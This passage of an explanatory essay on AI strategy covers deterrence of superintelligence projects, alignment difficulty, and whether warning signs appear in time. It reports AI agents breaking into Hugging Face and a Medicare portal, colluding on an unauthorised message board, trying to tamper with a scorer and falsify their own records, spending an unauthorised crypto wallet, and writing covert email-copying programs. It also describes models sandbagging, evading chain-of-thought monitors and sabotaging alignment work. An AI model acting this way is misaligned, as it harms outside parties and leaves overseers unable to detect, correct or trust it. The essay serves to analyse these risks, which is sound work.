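| Easy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Hard, but time helps | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Suppose sabotaging the project has a value of 0.2, after allowing for the risk of war. The enemy should then sabotage the project in all three cases, because it expects to do very badly even if the builder keeps control. Its view of how hard alignment is hardly affects the decision. For the builder, by contrast, going from the easy case to the nearly hopeless one lowers the value of racing from 0.95 to 0.05.

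This is why the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends less on alignment difficulty than Aschenbrenner's does. His advice works only if alignment can be solved in the time an American lead provides. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* happens only if alignment is too hard for a company in a hurry to solve. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can tell a government that its rivals will try to stop it, which may be true however well its alignment research is going.

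The argument is weaker for states that fear the builder less. In the table, the ordinary rival should tolerate the project if alignment is easy, and the ally should oppose it only if it puts the chance of losing control above 75 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, because they too would suffer if the builder lost control. That claim is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the risk of losing control, so an American ally that expected alignment to succeed would have much less reason to object.

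### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider three alternatives to deterrence. The first is to put almost no restrictions on AI developers. They dismiss this as neither credible nor coherent from a national security standpoint, since it addresses none of the three dangers.

A moratorium would halt development before AI became dangerously capable. If everyone obeyed, this would deal with loss of control more directly than anything else. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that states have no reliable way to check compliance, so each would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the others of doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja later argue that the threat of sabotage could help with this problem, because wary states are more likely to accept limits if they can detect and stop violations.

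The third alternative is a monopoly, in which one state tries to build superintelligence first, perhaps through a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan. Hendrycks argues that rivals would easily find the datacentres and sabotage them. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries or could not get a security clearance, and protecting the project from a superpower's spies would slow it down considerably.

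Mowshowitz agrees that racing for superintelligence without knowing how to control it would be unwise. But he thinks the paper overstates the certainty that a bid for monopoly would lead to escalation, since states have rarely launched preventive strikes even when they had good strategic reasons to. If he is right, the main argument against a monopoly is the danger of misalignment, and the choice of whether to race again depends on how hard alignment is.

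Superintelligence Strategy bases its objections to a moratorium and a monopoly on what rivals would do. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless could accept that a moratorium is hard to enforce and still prefer it to every alternative, while someone who thinks alignment is easy might want the United States to pursue a monopoly even if rivals might sabotage it.

### Whether MAIM would happen and whether it would be good

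In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney (2025) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates the prediction that rivals would prevent a race from the claim that this would be good. For the prediction to hold, China must expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it must attack or sabotage American AI projects as a result, and the United States must back down. He gives these steps probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones happen. Together they imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would delay AI development by at least six months.

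Misalignment makes little difference to this estimate because, as Delaney points out, a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both countries, which is no better for China than American dominance. But it matters a lot to whether MAIM is desirable. Delaney suggests comparing a long joint slowdown with an American race by multiplying the chance of solving alignment in each case by the value of the future that would follow if alignment is solved. The slowdown gives more time to solve alignment and leads to a future that the United States and China share, while the race gives less time and leads to one that the United States dominates. MAIM could also lead to nuclear war.

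Suppose an American official values the shared future at 0.7 and the American one at 1. In the hard case, slowing down raises the chance of keeping control from 40 to 80 per cent, so slowing down has an expected value of 0.56 and racing 0.40. If the official values a nuclear war at 0, they should favour MAIM as long as its chance of causing one is below 29 per cent. In the easy case, slowing down has an expected value of 0.68 and racing 0.95, so the official should prefer racing even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

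The two conclusions call for opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM might build datacentres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and choose not to give them the highest level of security. Delaney says supporters of racing might instead harden the datacentres and promise severe retaliation for any attack. An American government therefore has to take a view on alignment, even if China would threaten sabotage in any case. But Delaney recommends alignment research to both sides, since faster progress would shorten any pause.

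### When halting costs as much as being sabotaged

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, raised an objection that also makes alignment relevant again. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), they doubted that the threat of sabotage would work. As Hendrycks and Khoja report the argument, a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try.

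Let h be the value of halting and m the chance that sabotage succeeds. If sabotage leaves the state exactly where halting would have left it, trying is worth

(1 − m)(1 − p) + mh

This is greater than h whenever 1 − p is greater than h, however likely sabotage is, unless it is certain. The threat of sabotage then doesn't affect the state's decision, which depends only on how likely the state thinks it is to lose control. With h at 0.5, a state that puts this risk at 5 per cent should go ahead even if sabotage is 80 per cent likely, while a state that puts it at 60 per cent should stop even if nobody threatens it.

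Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing every attempt. Rivals would start with mild sabotage and escalate, and the state would have to spend a lot on protecting its project. Refusing to negotiate would also show that its intentions were hostile, and others could consider stronger measures. These consequences could make being sabotaged worse than halting. If they lowered the value of being sabotaged from 0.5 to 0.3, trying would be worth 0.43 to the state with a 5 per cent risk, so halting would be better.

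So deterrence has to be strongest against a state that believes it has solved alignment. Such a state has the most to gain by going ahead, and if it is overconfident, it is also the one others should most want to stop.

### What rivals believe about the risk

According to Mowshowitz, MAIM works only if each state takes superintelligence seriously, knows that at least one other major power does too, and expects that power to respond with sabotage that either succeeds or leads to total war. He worries that states might not believe the threat even if it is real. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might notice the danger too late.

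Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. This is a good reason to expect spying and preparations for cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence that a government would bomb a datacentre, because that could start a war.

One commenter on Hendrycks's post counted it as an advantage of MAIM that governments need only believe superintelligence is possible, without believing in the alignment problem. Believing it is possible is enough to make a state want to stop its rivals. But a state that also expects its own superintelligence to be safe has a strong reason to build one while sabotaging the others. A state that fears losing control has a reason to hold back its own project as well as its rivals'. MAIM may therefore lead to mutual restraint or to a race in which both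 sides attack each other's datacentres, depending on whether states believe in the alignment problem.

Another commenter argued that if the United States and China had very different estimates of the risk, they probably wouldn't agree to make their progress visible to each other. The more confident side would see inspections mainly as a way for the other to slow it down. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who rely on such transparency to make deterrence more stable over time.

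### Misalignment below the red line

A red line is a threshold that provokes sabotage when a state crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. Two of the three ways to lose control need not cross this line, because control can erode without any recursion and an unleashed agent might do great damage even if it cannot improve itself.

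A company can come close to a recursion without making its research fully autonomous. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 misleads people before AI takes over the research, and OpenBrain's employees still nominally supervise Agent-4 when it begins to scheme. OpenBrain could claim that its research wasn't fully autonomous because people approved every major step, even though they no longer understood what they were approving. A rival that watched OpenBrain's computers might see how much work Agent-4 did, but not whether it was aligned.

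*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a central assumption behind any plan of this kind, which is that outsiders can detect some level of capability while they still have time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Its author, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They add that if states could not respond in time, they could use inspections to enforce earlier limits.

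Earlier limits would leave a wider margin for error, but states would have to agree on them before the danger was obvious. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. An early limit on capability also protects against misalignment only indirectly. It works if systems below the limit are too weak to cause a disaster, whatever their goals.

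### What to do with the time gained

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say relatively little about how to align a superintelligence. They distinguish "tame" technical problems, which researchers can probably solve, from "wicked" ones, which keep changing and have no final solution. They class getting current AI systems to follow instructions as tame and preventing loss of control as a whole as wicked. Mowshowitz praises their account of how people might lose control but thinks their measures for controlling a recursion are insufficient. He says current methods of making AI follow instructions won't scale to superintelligence, and that if good answers existed, they would be a reason to go ahead instead of pursuing MAIM.

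Superintelligence Strategy does not rule out a recursion forever, but it recommends that any attempt take place in a controlled environment, after extensive preparation and without extreme competitive pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold back destabilising projects for some years, until states have a more stable system with better verification. Neither work gives a test for when alignment research has advanced far enough.

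It is uncertain how long sabotage would delay AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Mowshowitz is unsure that sabotage would reliably cause even a few months' delay, and doubts that a few months would achieve much. A single attack may therefore do little good. If so, most of the benefit would have to come from states holding back for years because they expect to be attacked.

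The red line could also hinder alignment research. Aschenbrenner wants millions of automated researchers to work out how to align the next generation of AI. From the outside, this might look much like the recursion that MAIM is supposed to prevent, since the same models and chips can do both kinds of research. If rivals sabotaged such a project, they would also destroy computing power it was using for safety. States might be able to allow automated alignment research under inspection, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from work on a more powerful successor. If they couldn't, MAIM would give people more time to solve alignment but block the method that Aschenbrenner considers the only realistic one.

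Later work from RAND proposes other ways to avoid war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, and aims to reduce the danger of conflict without disrupting American technological progress. If alignment is easy, their approach could be much safer than threatening to attack datacentres. But if alignment needs many more years of research, a strategy that does not slow American progress would not provide that time.

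## Whether misalignment would be seen before a catastrophe

Someone who opposes slowing AI development now may still plan to slow down once a clear warning sign appears. Aschenbrenner wants to save the American lead for that moment. The plan works only if convincing signs of misalignment appear before a catastrophe, and if the people in charge act on them.

Each condition can fail even if the others hold. A system that hides its aims well may leave no signs. If a monitor raises too many false alarms, people may not believe a true one. A company may believe the evidence but carry on because a rival is close. In *AI 2027*, the fictional committee sees signs of misalignment, finds them inconclusive and votes to continue. Real companies faced similar decisions in 2026.

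### How much an alarm proves

Suppose developers think a new system has a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned. They have a test that raises an alarm for 80 per cent of misaligned systems and 30 per cent of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would be misaligned, and 240 of those would set off the alarm. So would 210 of the 700 aligned systems. Misaligned systems would therefore account for 240 of the 450 alarms, so an alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 30 to 53 per cent.

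People who want to continue can still argue that the alarm is almost as likely to be false as true. A second test of the same quality would raise an alarm for 192 of the 240 misaligned systems and 63 of the 210 aligned ones, so two alarms would bring the probability of misalignment to 75 per cent. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 53 per cent.

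Whether a 53 per cent probability of misalignment justifies slowing down depends on how likely the rival is to overtake, so two officials who agree on the evidence can still vote differently. The thresholds below use the earlier formula and still value a superintelligence controlled by the rival at 0.3. They assume that a leader who races loses control exactly when its system is misaligned, that slowing down halves this risk, and that the rival runs the same risk as a racing leader. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking a leader who slows down, the leader should slow down once the probability of misalignment passes 38 per cent, so one alarm is enough. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance, the threshold is 68 per cent and the leader should wait for a second alarm.

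The example so far assumes that the system cannot influence the test. Now suppose a misaligned system can lower its own alarm rate to 30 per cent, the same as an aligned system's. The probability of misalignment then stays at 30 per cent whether or not the test raises an alarm, so the developers learn nothing from the result.

The main danger is that the developers don't know this. If they still think the test catches 80 per cent of misaligned systems, one test that finds nothing lowers their estimate of the chance that the system is misaligned to 11 per cent, and a second lowers it to 3 per cent, when it should still be 30 per cent. They would have been safer without the test, because they would have kept their original doubts.

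### Models that recognise a test

Researchers worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a misaligned model could use it to behave well only when somebody is checking. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert behaviour in models. According to MINT Research, OpenAI's o4-mini took covert actions in 8.7 per cent of cases and its o3 in 13.0 per cent, across 26 evaluations built to elicit them. In one experimental run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

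That is a large increase, but it would not yet have made the test in the example above useless. Suppose a misaligned model sets off the alarm 80 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and 30 per cent of the time when it does. An alarm would then raise the probability of misalignment to 53 per cent if awareness were 2 per cent, to 50 per cent if it were 20.6 per cent, and to only 33 per cent if it were 90 per cent. We can't tell from a single run how quickly models are approaching that level, and a model may also recognise a test without revealing it.

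Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, since an aligned model can recognise one too. Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that they were in an evaluation, and their guesses about how it worked gave them a reason to attack.

Developers can also try to provoke warning signs. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations to look for serious misbehaviour in models from six developers, including its own. People who doubt such results can call the situations artificial. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classed the Apollo study as a hazard rather than an incident because it described plausible harm but no actual harm. Anthropic could point to at least one real case, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a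 software library's maintainer to make him change his mind after he rejected its code.

### Reading what a model thinks

Developers can check a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains evidence of its misbehaviour. OpenAI measured monitorability in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model a reason to evade the monitors.

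OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately do poor work without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

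This is mostly evidence of what Astra can do, since the testers had told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

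But a model that is harder to monitor may receive fewer flags because the monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases. If Astra received 40 flags and the monitors still caught 80 per cent of cases, it misbehaved 50 times. If they caught only 40 per cent, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. The second case is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's monitors check actions as well as reasoning and Astra also did better on other alignment tests. Still, the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra misbehaved less or was caught less often.

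*Astra is hard to monitor* gives a very high chance that, within a year, developers will no longer be able to rely on the chain of thought as they do now. One reason for concern is that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing any text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

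Daniel Kokotajlo, in whose scenario the leading company gives up readable reasoning, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. He warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may require a less efficient design, which a company has less reason to accept if its rivals won't. Competition can therefore weaken the warning signs developers would need to decide that the competition had become too dangerous.

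### Ten weeks of signs before anyone understood them

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The first signs appeared two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

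A month later, OpenAI came close to stopping the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation. They saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the security holes it had found, but the people leading the response did not realise how important the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

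The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day. That was nine days after the attack began and about ten weeks after the first message between agents. OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. According to MINT Research, many agents stopped on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process shut them down, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later.

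There were plenty of warning signs, and some employees had seen them. The main failure was that nobody with the authority to stop the tests put the signs together in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. In the fictional vote in *AI 2027*, by contrast, the leaders hear the evidence and decide to take the risk.

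OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so they might do less well against a new kind.

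### Whether the agents had goals of their own

The agents had to find and exploit weaknesses in test software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Many agents were therefore stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt tried to establish why the agents acted as they did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them, and read about 1,300 records of what individual agents had thought and done.

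The agents had learned to cheat on every task within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers and disqualify them. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive or tamper with it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the cheats would have worked without the attack.

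OpenAI said the agents were pursuing the task it had given them. According to Fortune (2026), the company denied any malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run for the research model and that training had reinforced it. This is the failure Aschenbrenner feared from trial-and-error learning.

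However, some agents wrote that nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face, and then continued. Others gave up their own chance of success to help the group. According to MINT Research, at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Only three to six considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. A few agents refused to join because they thought the attack was unethical.

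The agents' behaviour partly fits the definition of adversarial misalignment. They put a good score ahead of doing the task as OpenAI intended, and they knowingly tried to deceive the program that judged them. But Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. There is no good evidence that they wanted to escape human control or were holding back to act later, so the attack is best understood as the reckless pursuit of a test score.

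This conclusion is less secure than the basic facts. The investigators studied only one week in July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. There was also too much material to read without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It left out evidence, made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

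The agents wrote frankly about cheating, which made it possible to reconstruct what they had done. An agent trying to deceive its developers would have had a reason to keep such thoughts out of its chain of thought. The Hugging Face attack therefore shows that reckless agents can leave clear evidence, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a scheming agent would.

### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

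On 18 June, another OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a public address. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records.

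The agent was researching public spending on medicine and got around the portal's restrictions. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the Australian breaches as accidental and not very sophisticated. Here too, the agent seems to have been pursuing an assigned task, with less evidence of deception than in the Hugging Face attack.

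OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review earlier training. By mid-October it had published details of 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one incident, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned about whether this was ethical and concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

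| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Payment from the cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | 10 to 14 weeks |

OpenAI learned of the largest attack soonest, partly because an outside victim noticed it. The smaller incidents could easily have stayed hidden if nobody had gone back to look for them. Detection delays this long would be dangerous during an intelligence explosion. At the peak speed in *AI 2027*, ten years of ordinary algorithmic progress would happen during a ten-week delay.

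The automated checks could also be unreliable, or sometimes misaligned themselves. Forlini describes a model that got round a government website's access controls and took 24 years of hospital data. The AI grader marked some of the model's responses correct. In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

There may be many more cases. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had made public. No court has examined the claim yet, and the state may be counting minor events that OpenAI would not call a loss of control. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

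Two days later, OpenAI disclosed an incident that is harder to explain as an agent pursuing its assigned task. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it wasn't sure. Even a very specific warning sign can therefore leave developers unsure what has gone wrong.

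### How the developers responded

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause set back its training, but OpenAI still released Astra, its most capable model that summer, on 3 September.

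The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused again in September because an agent had got round its internet restrictions in a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

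The shelved release is the best example so far of a warning sign working as people hope. A test found a problem before release, and OpenAI believed the result and gave up a product. But a model that openly oversteps its limits is fairly easy to catch, and the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with weaker evidence of a more dangerous failure.

Anthropic rated misalignment risk as "low" in September 2026, which need not contradict OpenAI's decision to pause. A developer may consider the risk low because it thinks its models have no dangerous goals, or that they are too weak or too closely watched to achieve any they have. The second reason can stop being true with the next model. A low rating also deserves less trust if it relies on monitors that a misaligned model could evade, as the two quiet tests in the alarm example showed.

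OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitors raise one of the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in June staff let the run continue because they did not think stopping it was necessary. The new rule makes sense even if many alarms are false, since a short pause in one run does little harm. It would be much harder to apply to a whole company, where pausing for a false alarm could mean losing months to a rival.

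Outsiders still depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that existing US transparency laws would not cover incidents of this kind. After another incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no clear standard to follow for reporting misalignment in training and testing. The company had not reported that incident separately because it considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

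In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This should make it harder for one on-call team's misjudgement to go unnoticed. The evaluators can publish their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to slow down, unless a government intervenes. By then, public calls for a coordinated slowdown had grown, partly because no company wanted to stop alone.

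### Small failures first, or only the visible ones

The events of 2026 could be evidence that small failures come first and make developers more careful. Models will probably be able to misbehave clumsily before they can misbehave without leaving a trace. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did try to falsify their records, but the investigators found only small, easily noticed tests of this, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The attack led OpenAI to pause training, find older incidents, extend its monitoring and invite outsiders in. If each failure has effects like these, developers might fix the worst problems before their models are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

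Cotra thinks this may have been the last such opportunity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she points out that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and were not trying very hard to fool people. A future group of agents that did try could hide its actions better. The investigators might also have missed more extensive falsification, because it would be meant to avoid notice. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She also worries that companies could cover up problems instead of solving them.

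She writes that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside the company. Nobody can measure that distance, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones the agents took. But her argument about warning signs requires only the modest assumption that agents could learn to hide from people about as well as they learned to work together.

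Fixing visible failures can leave developers with less apparent reason to slow down, even though the dangers they missed remain. Suppose a model has ten dangerous tendencies and its developers can detect eight. If they remove those eight, the model is much safer, but it looks perfect to them because they can't detect the remaining two. If training removes only six of the eight and teaches the model to hide the other two, four remain and the model still looks perfect.

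How worrying this is depends on whether developers remove the cause of a failure or only the behaviour they noticed. Blocking one route to the internet does little to make a model less likely to look for another. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which comes closer to addressing the cause. This training could fail if models learn to stop only when they detect signs of monitoring.

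Independent investigators could help tell the two apart. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. They could also train a model without parts of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour disappeared, developers would have good reason to think they had found the cause, and could look for it in models that had not yet misbehaved.

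Apollo's work at OpenAI will address hidden failures more directly by assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. A reassuring result would be much stronger evidence if the safeguards had first caught models that researchers had trained to deceive.

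## Whether a national lead is spent on safety or on more speed

A country that is ahead in the race and sees a convincing warning sign still needs time to act on it, and that time comes out of its lead. This is one reason Aschenbrenner wants the American lead to be large. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right, for example by doing extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. He thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could easily decide the outcome. With only two months, he argues, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race on for fear of China's own intelligence explosion.

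### What a six-month delay costs

Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might need a delay of about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If China kept going at the same pace, this would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. With a two-month lead, the United States could stop for at most two months before China caught up, and it would then have no lead left if a second problem arose.

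A leading country can also use its lead by moving computing power from capabilities to alignment. If capabilities progress slows in proportion to the computing power moved, moving half of it for a year uses up six months of the lead, the same as stopping completely for six months. But the models keep improving during that year, which gives alignment researchers better tools but also more dangerous systems to align.

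These sums assume that the rival moves as fast as the leader did. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by two months but works at half its pace, mainly because it has less computing power, so it would need about four months to catch up if OpenBrain stopped. A six-month stop would therefore leave OpenBrain behind by two months of DeepCent's slower progress, a smaller gap than the simple sum suggests.

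Theft can make the result much worse. If China steals the leader's best model on the first day of the delay, the whole lead is gone, and China can be six months ahead by the end. A stolen model soon goes out of date if the leader keeps racing, but during a pause it stays as good as the leader's best. Security therefore matters even more to a country that plans to pause. According to *Against racing to AGI*, experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only a company at level five could withstand a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state.

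Estimates of the lead vary widely. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that a Chinese model, Yi-Large, had matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. He expected that within a few years, better American algorithms would be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. At the tenfold yearly gain he predicted, that would be a lead of one or two years if both sides had equal clusters. He expected the United States to lose this advantage unless it quickly secured its laboratories. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the lead is only two months, partly because China has stolen an earlier model.

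Outsiders can easily misjudge a lead, because companies have their best models for some time before releasing them. If American companies held their models back for six months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a comparison of public models would make a twelve-month lead look like six.

A national lead is also different from a company's lead. AI 2027 starts with OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. If only OpenBrain paused for six months, its closest competitor would end up three months ahead. So even if the United States were two years ahead of China, no single American company could spend those two years on safety without falling behind the others. The government would have to make all the leading companies slow down or merge their projects.

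### What the delay buys

The value of a six-month lead for alignment research depends on whether AIs or people do the work. If AIs could do alignment research as fast as they do algorithmic research in September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, about 50 times the ordinary speed, they could do 25 years of work in six months. That would require AI researchers people can trust and enough computing power for their experiments. If people have to do the research themselves, they will get only six months of work done.

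| Who does the alignment research | Speed | Work done in six months | Work done in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI researchers with ample computing power | 50 | 25 years | 8 years 4 months |
| Trusted AI researchers with a fifth of that computing power | 10 | 5 years | 1 year 8 months |
| AI researchers whose work people must check | 2 | 1 year | 4 months |
| People alone | 1 | 6 months | 2 months |

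The second row assumes that speed falls in proportion to computing power, and the third uses the illustrative figure from the earlier discussion of automated research. On these numbers, a two-month lead with trusted AI researchers allows over eight years of work, while a two-year lead with people alone allows two. Whether a lead allows enough work therefore depends at least as much on whether the AI researchers can be trusted as on the lead's length.

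OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, is much closer to the bottom of the table than its speed suggests. Its AI, Agent-3, helps its roughly ten alignment researchers build experiments quickly, but they can't trust Agent-3's judgement, so they have to take the time to assess the results themselves.

Counting years of work can also mislead when the researcher is working against its overseers. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work only on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose it, since it has little reason to interfere with the rest. A company could therefore get honest work for nearly all of its 25 years of research and still lack the part it needed.

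Rivals also gain more ground during a delay when research is faster. If DeepCent reached a 50-fold pace too, a leader that fell four months behind would be behind by nearly 17 years of ordinary progress, unless both companies first ran into the limits of their methods. Faster research makes a delay more beneficial if AI can do the alignment work, but not if people have to do it. A leader that trusts its automated researchers should therefore save its lead for the middle of the explosion, as Aschenbrenner advises. A leader that doesn't trust them has reason to use its lead earlier, while its rivals are still slow, although it would then have to stop before the most alarming evidence appeared.

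### How OpenBrain uses its lead

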